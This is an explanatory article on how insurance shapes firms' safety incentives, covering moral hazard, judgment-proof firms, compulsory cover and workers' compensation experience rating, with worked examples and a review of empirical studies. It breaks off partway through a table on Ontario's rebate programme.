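# Insurers as private safety regulators of hazardous industries

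## How insurance changes a firm's reasons to spend on safety

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer takes regular payments and agrees in return to pay for certain losses. Firms that run dangerous operations, such as factories, steam boilers and nuclear power stations, buy it against damage to their own plant, injuries to their workers and claims from their neighbours. Insurers often send engineers to inspect the machinery, charge careful firms less, write safety requirements into the policy and turn some applicants away. Government safety agencies do much the same with inspections, fines and licences, which is why lawyers and economists speak of "regulation by insurance". These practices give a firm a financial reason to prevent accidents, but insurance also weakens that reason because the firm no longer pays for the accidents it has. It is therefore hard to say whether insurance makes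 an industry safer.

### What a policy contains

Most of the premium a firm pays its insurer covers the firm's expected loss, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by its cost. A plant with a 2% chance each year of a $50 million accident has an expected loss of $1 million a year. An insurer with a hundred such plants would see two accidents and $100 million of claims in an average year, so it must collect at least $1 million from each plant, plus something for its staff, its profit and the risk of a bad year.

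Few policies cover all of a large loss. The policyholder pays the first part, called the deductible, before the insurer pays anything. The policyholder also pays any loss above the policy limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, which lets them sell bigger policies than their own funds would support. However, the reinsurer then takes part of the gain when accidents become rarer.

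An insurer's interest in safety depends on whose losses the policy covers. When a boiler bursts, property insurance pays the owner for the wrecked boiler house, while liability insurance pays what the owner owes to the neighbours. An insurer that covers only the policyholder's own losses has little reason to care about harm to the neighbours. In an article for the Cato Institute, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue give the example of heavy cars. A large sport-utility vehicle protects its driver, which suits an insurer that pays for the driver's injuries, but it does more damage to whoever it hits, and only a liability insurer has to price that damage.

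### One safety measure, four firms

Take an invented plant that could cause a $50 million accident, with all the damage falling on outsiders. The law makes the owner pay whether or not the owner was at fault, a rule lawyers call strict liability. A safety measure costing $200,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $1 million to $500,000, so the measure is plainly worth having. Whether the owner buys it depends on how much of that $500,000 the owner gets to keep. (The owner here cares only about average costs and has no special dread of ruin.)

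| The firm | Yearly gain from the measure | Buys it? | Yearly chance of the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, $60 million of assets | $500,000 | Yes | 1% |
| Uninsured, $10 million of assets | $100,000 | No | 2% |
| Fully insured, same premium whatever it does | $0 | No | 2% |
| Fully insured, premium follows the measure | $500,000 | Yes | 1% |

The firm with $10 million declines to spend the $200,000 because it cannot lose more than it has. Its expected loss would fall from 2% of $10 million to 1%, saving it only $100,000. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are smaller than the damages a court could order it to pay. In the standard treatment, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) pointed out that a party with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. The problem also affects large firms, such as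 his other example, an electric utility with $100 million of assets and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

Firms can be judgment-proof to different degrees. In the invented case, the measure pays for itself once the firm has $20 million to lose, although a firm of that size could still cover only two-fifths of the damage. The threshold also depends on the legal rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so buying the measure would remove the firm's liability altogether instead of halving it, and the break-even point would drop to $10 million. Shavell finds more generally that a shortage of assets weakens care less under negligence than under strict liability.

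The firm with full insurance at a flat premium shows moral hazard, the fall in a policyholder's incentive to prevent losses once an insurer pays for them. The safety measure would not reduce what the firm pays for accidents or insurance. A deductible restores some of the lost incentive, but each $1 million of deductible makes the measure worth only another $10,000 a year to the firm. The firm would buy the measure only if the deductible reached $20 million, which is more than the smaller firm has.

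A premium tied to the safety measure works far better. It falls from $1 million to $500,000 when the firm installs the equipment, leaving the firm $300,000 ahead after the equipment's $200,000 cost. The discount need not be accurate, since anything above $200,000, or two-fifths of the true reduction in risk, is enough here. The firm now has a stronger reason to be careful than it had when it was uninsured, with only $10 million at stake. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) gives a smaller example. A person with $100,000 of assets gains $100 by cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point, but gains $500 with $500,000 of cover from an insurer who can see the improvement.

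### Why the poorer firm would not buy the cover

The $10 million firm would not choose to buy that policy. Full cover costs it at least $700,000 a year ($500,000 for the premium and $200,000 for the measure). Going without costs it an average of $200,000 a year, because it has a 2% annual chance of losing its $10 million. The first $40 million of cover would do nothing for its owners, because without insurance the firm could not have paid that money to the victims.

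Fear of ruin can lead a firm to buy insurance it would otherwise decline. Shavell proves that where insurers can observe care, risk-averse injurers buy no cover below some critical level of assets and full cover above it. Injurers who care only about average losses buy none if their assets are less than the harm. The invented firm's owners would buy cover only if avoiding a 2% risk of losing $10 million were worth an extra $500,000 a year to them, two and a half times the risk's average cost of $200,000.

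This is the case for compulsory insurance. If the law requires the plant to have $50 million of cover to operate, and the insurer can see what the plant does, the firm pays for the whole expected harm through its premium and so buys the measure. The requirement also affects whether the plant runs at all. Suppose it earns $600,000 a year before any accident costs. Without insurance, it stays open and imposes $1 million of expected harm a year. With compulsory cover, its safety and insurance bill is $700,000 a year, so it closes. This is the right result, because the plant costs more than it earns even with the measure in place.

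These effects depend on whether the insurer can observe the firm's care. If the safety measure cost $80,000, the uninsured $10 million firm would buy it, because it would save the firm $100,000. The same firm would not buy it if it were forced to insure fully at a flat premium. Shavell finds that under compulsory full cover, injurers take efficient care if insurers can observe it and no care if they cannot. He imagines a utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy. It might skip extra inspections or better operator training that it would have paid for with its own $200 million at risk. Partial cover can also weaken the incentive to take care, because paying the premium leaves the insured with less to lose. In Shavell's 2005 article, someone with $200,000 faces a possible $1 million liability and pays $30,000 for $500,000 of cover. An accident would ruin this person with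 or without the policy, but after paying the premium they have only $170,000 at risk.

Instead of requiring insurance, regulators can require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. This keeps the firms' own money at stake, but it excludes firms that could afford to pay for the average harm they cause. A chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 might need $2 million in assets to operate. Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement is better than an asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care firms take, but that either policy may be better when they cannot.

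*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a survey by a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, reports that studies of environmental liability find strong signs that judgment-proof firms take less care. For evidence that insurance mandates can help, it relies on Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling, bankruptcy and environmental risk.

### The argument that insurers can regulate better than governments

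Ben-Shahar and Logue see insurers as doing much more than setting prices. Their *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) argues that private insurance markets "can and sometimes do outperform the government in regulating conduct", a view that Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have since disputed.

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that information and competition can make insurers better safety regulators than public agencies. Insurers need accident data to price policies, pool it through shared rating bureaus, and lose money when they misprice risk. A public inspector sees only a small sample of activity and does not bear the financial losses from mistakes. Premiums also allow for differences between firms. Suppose a measure that prevents $500,000 of harm usually costs $200,000 but would cost one plant $600,000. A uniform rule would make that plant spend the $600,000, whereas a priced policy would let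 it pay a higher premium instead. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare such premiums to a pollution tax. They do not claim that insurers are always superior, and they accept that insurers' incentives sometimes differ from society's.

Set out as steps, the argument needs five things to be true:

1. The insurer can observe how much care the firm takes.
2. Premiums or policy terms follow what the insurer observes.
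3. The firm responds to them.
4. The insurer recovers what it spends on prevention.
5. Lower claims mean less harm.

Shavell expects insurers to do well where they can verify a safety device cheaply and badly where the danger lies in how people behave, as with the training of a reactor's operators. Ben-Shahar and Logue partly answer this in the Cato Institute article. A policyholder may know which precautions it has taken without knowing what they are worth, while an insurer that has seen thousands of claims often does know. Pollution insurers send engineers to examine how a landfill is built and give instructions on the spot. The point about expertise is fair, but it does not address conduct that changes after the engineer leaves.

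Premiums should follow risk because an insurer that charges everyone the same will lose its safest customers to a rival. But writing alone three years later, Logue (2015) concedes in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* that some insurers adjust premiums barely or not at all because gathering the information costs too much. He adds that an insurer cannot compel anybody. It can raise the price or cancel the policy, but a firm can leave if it is free to go uninsured or has an offer from a less strict insurer.

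Insurers have trouble recovering the cost of prevention because most policies last one year. Suppose an insurer pays $800,000 once for an improvement that lowers expected claims by $500,000 every year. If the firm, now a better risk, takes a cheaper quote from a competitor after the first year, the insurer is left $300,000 short. Insurers that give safety advice also risk liability. In most American states, an insurer that undertakes to make a plant safer and does it carelessly may have to compensate the people who get hurt. Officials at several large insurers told Logue that they hold back on advice for this reason, though he could not check this.

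In liability insurance, fewer claims do not always mean less harm. An insurer pays when the law holds its policyholder responsible, so it saves as much when the policyholder escapes liability for an accident as when the policyholder prevents one. Trout gives the example of a firm that destroys records of its own negligence, which lowers its liability without preventing any injury. He considers this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail, and favours strict and clear liability rules because they leave less to gain from legal manoeuvring.

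### Why an insurer might want fewer accidents

If nothing ever burned, nobody would buy fire insurance, so it is reasonable to wonder why an insurer would work to reduce fires.

An insurer gains from reducing a plant's risk partly because the premium is fixed in advance, so it keeps the money it would have paid out for any accident that is prevented. If a plant pays $1 million for a year's cover, equal to its expected claims, halving its risk saves the insurer an expected $500,000. Competition gives insurers another reason, because one that accepts the higher risk would lose business to a rival that reduces it. The rival could offer the plant cover for $600,000 if it installs a $200,000 safety measure that halves the risk. The plant would then spend $800,000 instead of $1 million, and the rival would still collect $100,000 more than its expected claims.

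Trout adds that large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it, and that a firm's willingness to take precautions helps an insurer identify good customers. A mutual insurer has the clearest motive to prevent losses, because the policyholders who would suffer them are also its owners. Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat, however, have argued that insurers sometimes raise risks on purpose to build long-term demand. The competitive argument above is weakest where few rivals can make a better offer, so their concern applies most in a concentrated market, at least if the insurer is not a mutual.

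### Net regulatory effect

An insurer can do useful safety work and still leave an industry more dangerous than it would have been without insurance, because insurance also creates moral hazard. Trout uses "net regulatory effect" to mean the reduction in harm that remains after subtracting the harm caused by moral hazard. He measures it against a baseline, usually the same firms facing liability without insurance. Larger policy limits create more moral hazard, so the insurer must prevent more harm before the net effect is positive.

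The effect of insurance depends on what the firm would have done without it. For the $10 million firm, a policy whose premium depends on whether the firm buys the safety measure cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, a net regulatory effect of $500,000 a year in avoided expected harm. The same policy has no effect on the $60 million firm's risk, because that firm would have bought the measure anyway, and a flat premium would double its risk. Trout concludes that insurance can reduce harm only where something has already distorted the firm's incentives. Lack of assets is the classic case, and he also lists overconfident managers and the expectation of a government bailout.

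A premium discount for safe equipment is poor evidence by itself that insurance makes firms safer, since careful firms may have collected it for what they would have done anyway. Parts of Ben-Shahar and Logue's case went beyond the evidence when it first appeared. Sharkey (2012), in a favourable review titled *Insurance as Safety Regulator*, credited them with not shying away from claims that "still await empirical testing". In car insurance, where researchers have plenty of data, there is evidence of both reduced care and improved safety. Trout cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers took out insurance. He also cites Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, who found that drivers who accepted monitoring in exchange for a possible discount were safer to begin with and then became 30% safer still. The second result suggests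 that monitoring can improve safety, but these drivers already had insurance, so it doesn't show whether they drove more safely than they would have without insurance.

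## Experience rating: how past injuries set the next premium

Workers' compensation insurance covers medical treatment and part of the lost wages for American employees hurt at work, regardless of who was at fault. In exchange, workers generally give up the right to sue their employer. Nearly every state requires employers to have this insurance, though Texas lets private firms opt out. This is close to the case Shavell studied, in which the law makes firms insure fully and the outcome depends on whether the insurer can observe how much care they take. An insurer cannot watch thousands of roofing crews and kitchens, but it knows what their injuries cost. Experience rating therefore bases a policyholder's premium partly on its own past losses.

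### From class rate to premium

An employer's premium is its payroll in hundreds of dollars multiplied by a class rate and an experience modification. The class rate reflects average losses in one line of work. The modification, or "mod", compares the employer's own losses with that average. A mod of 1.00 leaves the premium unchanged, 0.80 cuts it by a fifth and 1.25 raises it by a quarter. In most states, the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), a bureau that collects claims data from insurers, calculates the mod.

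NCCI's guide for employers, *ABCs of Experience Rating*, gives the example of a company that pays $200,000 to roofers, insured at $63.17 per $100 of pay, and $70,000 to clerical staff, insured at $0.75 per $100. The premium is $126,865 before the company's experience modification factor, or mod, of 1.25 raises it to $158,581. Per dollar of pay, the class rates make a roofer 84 times as expensive to insure as a clerk. This discourages dangerous work, but one careful roofing company can hardly change the average for the whole trade, so its own safety record affects its premium only through the mod.

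According to NCCI's *Basics of Experience Rating* (2020), 740,000 employers qualified for a mod in 2019, and employers that qualify cannot decline it. The bureau calculates the mod and every insurer must apply it, so an employer with many injuries keeps its record when it changes insurers. A buyer of the business generally inherits the record too. This addresses part of Logue's concern that a firm can leave a strict insurer for a more lenient one.

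### The modification formula

O'Brien, Mattei and colleagues (2024), in *NCCI's Experience Rating Plan Manual for Workers Compensation and Employers Liability Insurance*, set out the rules for Texas, which most other states share. The formula is:

Modification = [Ap + W × Ae + (1 − W) × Ee + B] ÷ [E + B]

- E is expected losses, meaning what an average employer with the same payroll in the same line of work would lose over the period, usually three years.
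- Ap is actual primary losses, the part of each of the firm's claims up to a dollar amount called the split point.
- Ae is actual excess losses, the part of each claim above the split point.
- Ee is expected excess losses, the part of E that an average employer would have above the split point.
- W is the weight on excess losses. It lies between 0 and 1 and is generally higher for bigger firms.
- B is the ballast, a sum on both the top and the bottom of the fraction that holds the mod close to 1. It grows with the firm, but more slowly than E does.

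The formula is easier to read after some rearranging. If Ep stands for expected primary losses, so that E = Ep + Ee, then:

Modification = 1 + [(Ap − Ep) + W × (Ae − Ee)] ÷ (E + B)

A firm with exactly average losses gets a mod of 1. Each extra dollar of primary loss adds 1 ÷ (E + B) to the mod, and each extra dollar of excess loss adds only W times as much.

Actuaries use the term "credibility" for the weight, from 0 to 1, that a premium formula gives to a firm's observed losses rather than to the expected average. A formula in Washington State's rules multiplies the firm's own losses by a credibility percentage and the expected losses by the remainder. In NCCI's formula, the credibility of primary losses is E ÷ (E + B), and the credibility of excess losses is W times that figure.

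Credibility rises with size because a small firm's record mostly reflects luck. Under the current Texas values, the average claim, as the formula counts it, is $7,050. A firm with $20,000 of expected losses should therefore have about three claims in three years. If injuries occur at random, its actual count will typically differ from that by about 60%, even if its safety doesn't change. A firm with $1 million of expected losses should have about 142 claims, and chance will typically change that number by only 8%.

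For a similar reason, large losses count only in part. NCCI's guide compares a worker in their 20s who dies leaving a spouse and three children with a worker in their 50s who dies with no dependents. The first death costs the insurer far more, although the employer may have been no more careless. According to the guide, an employer that had ten $5,000 losses is also likely to cost more in future than one that had a single $50,000 loss, because any of the ten accidents could have been serious.

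In the guide's sample worksheet, an invented employer's many small injuries cancel the benefit of having few expensive ones. The employer has $176,190 of expected losses and $100,569 of actual losses, which is 43% below average, yet its mod is 1.00. Its primary losses were $12,412 above expectation. Its excess losses were $88,033 below expectation, but because W is 0.14, they earned it a credit of only about $12,325.

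### Where the bureaus draw the line

NCCI used to set one split point for most of its states, $18,000 in 2021. It introduced a new method in 36 states between November 2023 and August 2024, according to the broker Gallagher's *Upcoming Workers Compensation Updates*. Each state now has its own split point, chosen so that about 40% of expected losses are primary. NCCI also lowered the cap on how much of any one claim can count, according to the Oregon insurer SAIF's summary, *How does NCCI plan to accomplish performance improvement*. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Advisory Loss Costs* put the state's split point at $16,000 and its cap at $113,500 from July 2026.

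Some states run their own plans. New York's rating board, NYCIRB, gives its formula as (Ap + Ee) ÷ E in its *Workers Compensation Market Update* (2022). The formula no longer includes actual excess losses, and credibility now comes from a split point that varies with the employer's size. The board made the change after a review found that the old credits and debits were too small to adjust premiums for individual firms, according to the broker Marsh's guide, *Understanding changes to the New York state experience rating formula*. California's bureau also counts each claim only up to a threshold that depends on the firm.

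These bureaus try to predict next year's losses, and a formula that predicts well may not give firms the best incentives to be careful. A death that was largely bad luck is a poor predictor of next year's claims, so a forecaster is right to discount it, but the discount also weakens the firm's incentive to prevent such deaths. California's law makes safety incentives the main purpose of experience rating, and its bureau, WCIRB, reports that claims fell after firms became rated. Taken alone, NCCI's new weights weaken the incentive for small firms by giving less weight to their own claims, and they give more weight to those of large firms, although the new split points complicate the result.

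### One injury, two firms

Suppose a worker's injury costs $50,000 and the split point is $18,500, roughly NCCI's common figure before the change. The primary part is then $18,500 and the excess part is $31,500. The table shows how the injury would affect two hypothetical firms, one with a premium of $10,000 and the other with a premium of $500,000. The values of E, W and B are illustrative.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
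|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium before the mod | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected losses over three years (E) | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Weight on excess losses (W) | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Ballast (B) | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Part of the injury that counts ($18,500 + W × $31,500) | $20,075 | $34,250 |
| Rise in the mod (that part ÷ (E + B)) | 0.502 | 0.031 |
| Extra premium each year | $5,019 | $15,568 |
| Extra premium over three years | $15,056 | $46,705 |
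| Share of the $50,000 paid back | 30% | 93% |

The small firm's premium rises by half and the large firm's by 3%, but the large firm pays back three times as much. The result is similar with Texas's actual split point, weights and ballast for firms of these sizes. The small firm would pay back 24% and the large one 94%.

The share of the injury's cost that a firm pays back through later premiums measures how much of its incentive to prevent the injury remains once it is insured, at least for a firm that could have paid for the injury itself. Moral hazard therefore reduces the small firm's incentive to prevent this injury by about 70% and the large firm's by about 7%. A safety measure that costs $2,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of the injury by ten percentage points would prevent $5,000 of insured losses a year on average, so it is worth buying. The large firm would save about $4,670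 in later premiums and has good reason to buy it. The small firm would save about $1,500 and might not buy it unless it also expects to avoid costs that no policy covers, such as lost production and training a replacement.

Some firms are too small to be experience rated, so their injury records don't affect their premiums. Texas requires $10,000 of premium over the latest two years, or an average of $5,000 a year over a longer record, and gives every firm below that a mod of 1.00. WorkCompCentral's *WCIRB Submits Regulatory Filing* (2026) reports that California's bureau proposed raising its threshold from $10,800 to $11,700.

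Insurers could charge small firms more after an injury, but the firms would then have less insurance. To recover the full cost of a $50,000 injury in three years, an insurer would have to add $16,667 a year to a $10,000 premium. Firms buy insurance to avoid bills of that size, and in most cases the increase would penalize them for bad luck.

### Caps and delays

A mod also responds less to an accident the worse it is. The next table uses the Texas values for the same two firms.

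| Accident | Small firm pays back | Large firm pays back |
|---|---|---|
| One $5,000 injury | 57% | 140% |
| One $50,000 injury | 24% | 94% |
| One $500,000 injury | 3% | 19% |
| One accident injuring several people, $10 million in total | 0.3% | 2% |

The large firm pays back more than the cost of a small injury because the mod multiplies its whole premium, which covers the insurer's expenses as well as expected losses. This could tempt a firm to pay a doctor's bill itself and not report the injury. NCCI therefore counts only 30% of any claim that involves medical costs but no lost wages. California excludes the first $250 of every claim for the same reason, according to WCIRB's *2019 California Experience Rating Changes*.

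The figures fall at the bottom of the table because of the caps. Only the first $113,500 of a claim counts, and an accident that injures several people counts for at most $227,000 in total. Another cap limits the mod to 1.10 + 0.0004 × E ÷ G, where G is the average claim in thousands of dollars. For the small firm in Texas, that limit is about 2.23, which it would reach only after four $50,000 injuries in three years.

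These rules protect firms from ruin, but under them experience rating gives firms almost no more financial reason to prevent a disaster than to prevent a smaller serious accident. An explosion that kills 20 workers raises the mod no more than one that seriously injures two. Experience rating still reduces the risk of explosions if the precautions that prevent minor injuries also prevent explosions. But the two may have different causes. A chemical plant with few falls and a corroded pressure vessel would get a discount for its good record until the vessel exploded.

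Premiums also respond to injuries after a delay. The mod for a policy starting in January 2021 uses the policies that began in 2017, 2018 and 2019, because insurers need time to value and report claims. A worker's injury in June 2019 first affects the premium 18 months later, and the surcharge lasts until the end of 2023. For a firm that discounts future money at 8% a year, the delay cuts the shares in the worked example from 93% to about 77% and from 30% to about 25%. A firm that became safer at the start of 2021 would see the first effect on its premium in 2023 and the full effect only in 2025.

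The mod depends on the cost of claims, including the insurer's estimate of future payments on them. An employer can therefore lower it by getting injured workers back to their jobs sooner. NCCI presents this as a benefit of the system, and an earlier return often benefits the worker too, but it does not prevent injuries.

### Retrospective rating and large deductibles

Bigger employers can choose policies that tie the price more closely to their losses. Under retrospective rating, the insurer recalculates the premium for a policy year after the year ends, based on that year's injuries. A typical formula multiplies the year's losses by a factor for the cost of handling claims, adds a fixed basic premium, and then adds tax. The contract also sets a minimum and a maximum premium.

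Suppose the large firm agrees to a basic premium of $100,000, a claims factor of 1.1, a tax multiplier of 1.03 and a maximum of $650,000. A $50,000 injury then adds $56,650 to the premium, or 113% of the injury's cost. The insurer usually first recalculates the premium about six months after the policy ends, then again each year as the claims develop. Once the year's losses pass about $483,000, the premium reaches its maximum and further injuries add nothing to that year's bill, though they can still raise the firm's later mods.

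With a large deductible, the insurer pays the injured worker and then bills the employer for the cost up to an agreed amount per claim, often $250,000 or more. At $250,000, the employer bears the full cost of a $50,000 injury within months, and half the cost of a $500,000 one, compared with the 19% it would pay back through experience rating alone. In most states the claim also counts in full towards the mod, but the mod applies to a much smaller premium.

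The insurer has to pay the worker even if the employer goes bankrupt, so it normally demands collateral before selling a large-deductible policy. This keeps large deductibles out of reach of many of the small firms whose incentives are weakest. Small deductibles are easier to get, but they shift a smaller share of losses to employers where the work is most dangerous. Under the Texas values, a $25,000 deductible would shift about 57% of expected losses to employers in the least hazardous group of occupations and only about 23% in the most hazardous group, where a few severe injuries make up more of the cost.

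### Diseases that appear decades later

Experience rating works poorly for occupational disease. Asbestos can cause cancer 30 or more years after a worker breathes it in, but the mod is calculated only from policies that began between 21 and 57 months earlier. A standard policy covers a disease if the worker's last exposure fell within the policy period. A worker who left an insulation plant in 1990 and fell ill in 2025 would therefore have a claim on the 1990 policy, which dropped out of the mod in the mid-1990s. The plant might have had an excellent mod in 1990, and its premium would never have reflected the illness.

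Losses from diseases that appear sooner can also be left out of the mod calculation. NCCI's rules exclude black lung, the coal miners' disease, entirely and limit the total disease losses that can count from any one policy year. If an employer is deciding whether to spend money on ventilation or guardrails, only the guardrails are likely to lower its mod.

Retrospective rating has much the same problem, since the insurer and employer often agree to settle the final premium long before a slow disease appears. With a large deductible, the employer in principle still owes its share when a worker claims on an old policy. But the firm must still exist to pay it, and the managers who decided how much dust to allow will probably have retired by then.

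## Whether experience rating reduces injuries

An employer can lower an experience-rated premium by preventing injuries, but also by discouraging workers from reporting them, disputing claims, or pressing injured workers to return before they have healed. Most researchers have only claims records, so when claims fall they have to work out whether fewer people got hurt.

Under experience rating, an employer can save money by hiding a claim. Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury (2012), in *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance*, calculated that one $3,700 claim added $12,000 over three years to the premiums of a California employer just large enough for experience rating. That employer would save $8,300 by paying the worker's costs itself and not reporting the claim.

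Injuries also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to insurance. According to Econlib's *Job Safety*, the American workplace death rate fell from 37 per 100,000 workers in 1933 to 18 in 1970, so an insurance reform at almost any time in between would have appeared to save lives. Similarly, a firm whose premium goes up has usually just had an unusually bad year for claims, and its claims will tend to fall afterwards whatever it does, an effect called regression to the mean.

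Most studies compare employers whose premiums closely follow their claims with employers whose premiums follow them loosely or not at all. Because both groups are insured, the comparison can show that experience rating restores some of the care lost to moral hazard, but not that insurance makes employers safer overall than they would be without it.

### Benefit increases and deaths

In *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* (1985), the economist John Ruser looked for the effect of experience rating by studying how injury rates change when injured workers' benefits go up. Higher benefits give workers more reason to file claims and perhaps less reason to be careful, so recorded injuries tend to rise. Higher benefits also make each injury more expensive for an employer whose premium follows its claims, which should limit the rise. Ruser therefore predicted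 that higher benefits would raise injury rates less in large firms, because they are more fully experience rated.

He tested this on 25 American manufacturing industries from 1972 to 1979 and published the results in the *RAND Journal of Economics*. The prediction held for injuries of all kinds, but the evidence was weaker for injuries that made workers miss days of work.

Comparing large firms with small ones helps to remove trends that affect both. However, large firms differ in many other ways, such as having full-time safety staff, that could also change how they respond. The weaker result for lost-workday injuries also calls for caution. One would expect this if some of the effect were under-reporting, because a firm can more easily leave a cut hand unreported than a broken leg.

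Deaths are much harder to conceal than injuries. Michael Moore and Viscusi (1989), in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths at work. They estimated that the death rate would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation, which would mean the system prevents at least one in six of the deaths that would otherwise occur. Moore and Viscusi (1992), a chapter in *Social Insurance in Market Contexts*, reached a similar conclusion. Duke University funded that work through Viscusi's endowed chair and a business school fund.

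This study comes closest of those here to estimating a net regulatory effect. Moore and Viscusi concluded that the safety incentive from higher premiums outweighed moral hazard, by which they mainly mean that workers may take less care or stay off work longer when benefits are generous. They inferred the 20% from how death rates varied with the level of benefits, not from a comparison of experience-rated employers with others, and then extended that relationship down to no benefits at all. But abolishing workers' compensation would restore workers' right to sue, and the threat of lawsuits would prevent some deaths. The estimate is therefore good evidence that employers respond when injuries cost them more, but weaker evidence that insured employers are safer than uninsured employers who face lawsuits.

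### Small employers in California

Only firms above a certain size are experience rated, so researchers can compare firms just above the threshold with similar competitors just below it.

Neuhauser and colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley, and the research organization RAND, studied employers whose premiums were within 30% of California's threshold for experience rating, then about $8,000 a year. The state's Commission on Health and Safety and Workers' Compensation paid for the work. Using about 380,000 observations, they found that becoming experience rated reduced injuries and their costs by 8% to 16% by the third year, depending on the statistical method. They presented these figures at a conference and labelled parts of the presentation preliminary. WorkCompCentral later reported that the RAND study had found a 6% to 9% fall in losses.

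They also looked for signs that employers were hiding claims. Small claims are easier to hide than big ones, so hiding claims should raise the average cost of the remaining ones. Suppose a group of employers has eight claims of $1,000 and two of $21,000, an average of $5,000. If it hides half the small claims, the average rises to about $7,700. If it instead prevents half the small injuries and half the large ones, the average stays at $5,000.

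Neuhauser and colleagues found no change in the average and concluded that employers had become safer. This is the most direct test for hidden claims in any of these studies, but it could miss some. An employer that hid small claims would raise the average, but hurrying its seriously injured workers back to their jobs could offset the rise.

The same researchers checked whether insurers would charge small employers for their claims if no rule required it. A single $10,000 claim in the previous three years raised a rated employer's premium by about 15.6%. For employers too small for a mod, where insurers could make their own adjustments, the increase was about 0.5%. Ignoring one claim is probably reasonable when forecasting a small firm's losses, but it means the safety incentive here came almost entirely from a compulsory formula and very little from the competition between insurers on which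 Ben-Shahar and Logue rely.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?*, a study for WCIRB, California's rating bureau, whose members are insurers. The study compared 5,309 newly rated employers just above the threshold with 2,644 unrated ones just below it. In the first year, claim frequency (claims per dollar of payroll) fell 17% more among the newly rated employers. For claims that involved time off work, it fell 36% more.

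Neither figure is statistically significant. Most of these employers had no claims in the four years, which left little to compare. Given the standard error that Zhang and colleagues report, the estimated 17% fall is compatible with anything from a 41% fall to a 17% rise. WCIRB's press summary listed the 17% first and did not mention this uncertainty. The estimate is in the same direction as that of Neuhauser's larger study but adds little to the evidence.

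### When a good record turns bad

Zhang and colleagues have stronger evidence about employers who were already experience rated. They compared 14,757 employers whose mod rose from below 1.00 to above 1.00, by an average of 0.34, with 226,177 other rated employers between 2008 and 2019.

Regression to the mean is a serious problem because a mod usually jumps after a bad year. These employers had about 200 claims per $100 million of payroll two years before the higher mod took effect. The next year they had 121, although they were still paying the old, lower premium. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that drop would have looked like an effect of experience rating. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using as their baseline the 121 claims, from a year that did not count towards the new mod.

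From that point, claim frequency fell 3% more than at other rated employers in the first year of the higher mod and 8% more by the third. Claims with time off work fell 11% more by the third year. The two third-year differences would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and the first-year difference just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Starting a year later removes the effect of a single run of bad luck, but not the effect of a real problem that would have slowly gone away by itself, such as a reckless foreman who retires after two years. At the starting point, these employers still had about 40% more claims per dollar of payroll than the others, before any adjustment for industry and size, so some of the later fall may have come from such problems going away.

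The effect also varied by industry. In construction, claims fell 15% more by the third year, while the differences in manufacturing and hospitality were small enough to be chance. Builders have reasons besides the premium to care about their mod. Some clients refuse bids from contractors whose mod is too high, and in California a mod of 1.25 or more can trigger a government safety inspection. If builders responded to those threats, part of the effect came from clients and inspectors, who used the mod that the insurance bureau supplied.

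Medium-sized employers responded most, with an 8% larger fall on average over three years, compared with 5% for large employers and a statistically insignificant 2% for small ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small employers cannot afford much new safety equipment, and that many large ones may already have large-deductible policies. The mod formula's weaker incentive for small firms would also help explain the pattern.

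The research behind these figures did not test whether employers become less careful about safety after a lower experience modification factor reduces their premiums. If some do, the overall effect on injuries is smaller than the figures suggest.

Zhang and colleagues argue that hidden claims are unlikely to explain the decline, because claims for injuries requiring time off are difficult to suppress and fell by more than the total. Research from Canada makes this argument less convincing.

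### Ontario's rebates and surcharges

Ontario's workers' compensation board introduced a program called New Experimental Experience Rating, or NEER, in 1984. It eventually covered employers outside construction with yearly premiums of at least $25,000. Each employer first paid the average rate for its line of business, and after the year ended the board worked out a rebate or a surcharge:

Rebate or surcharge = rating factor × (actual claims costs − expected claims costs)

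The rating factor was the share of the difference between expected and actual claims that the employer bore. An employer whose claims were lower than expected received a rebate. For example, an employer with $100,000 of expected claims and $60,000 of actual claims got back $16,000 if its factor was 40% and $40,000 if it was 100%. Larger employers had higher factors.

Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues at the Institute for Work & Health, a not-for-profit research organization in Toronto, studied the employers in the program from 1998 to 2007 (*Policy and Practice in Health and Safety*, 2012). The institute puts the sample at 21,558 firms. They used eight kinds of claims record to estimate how outcomes differed between firms with higher and lower rating factors, adjusting for industry, calendar year, unemployment and whether the workforce was growing. The table shows their estimates for a rating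 factor 10% higher, such as 44% instead of 40%.

| Outcome per full-time worker | Difference with a 10% higher rating factor |
|---|---|
| All claims | No clear difference |
| Claims with time off work | 1.4% lower |
| Claims without time off work | 0.4% higher |
| Days on benefits | 3.7% lower |
| Permanent impairments | No clear difference |
| Permanent impairments without time off work | 3.4% higher |
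| Denied claims | 4.4% higher |
| Claims where the employer was excused part of the cost | 2.5% higher |

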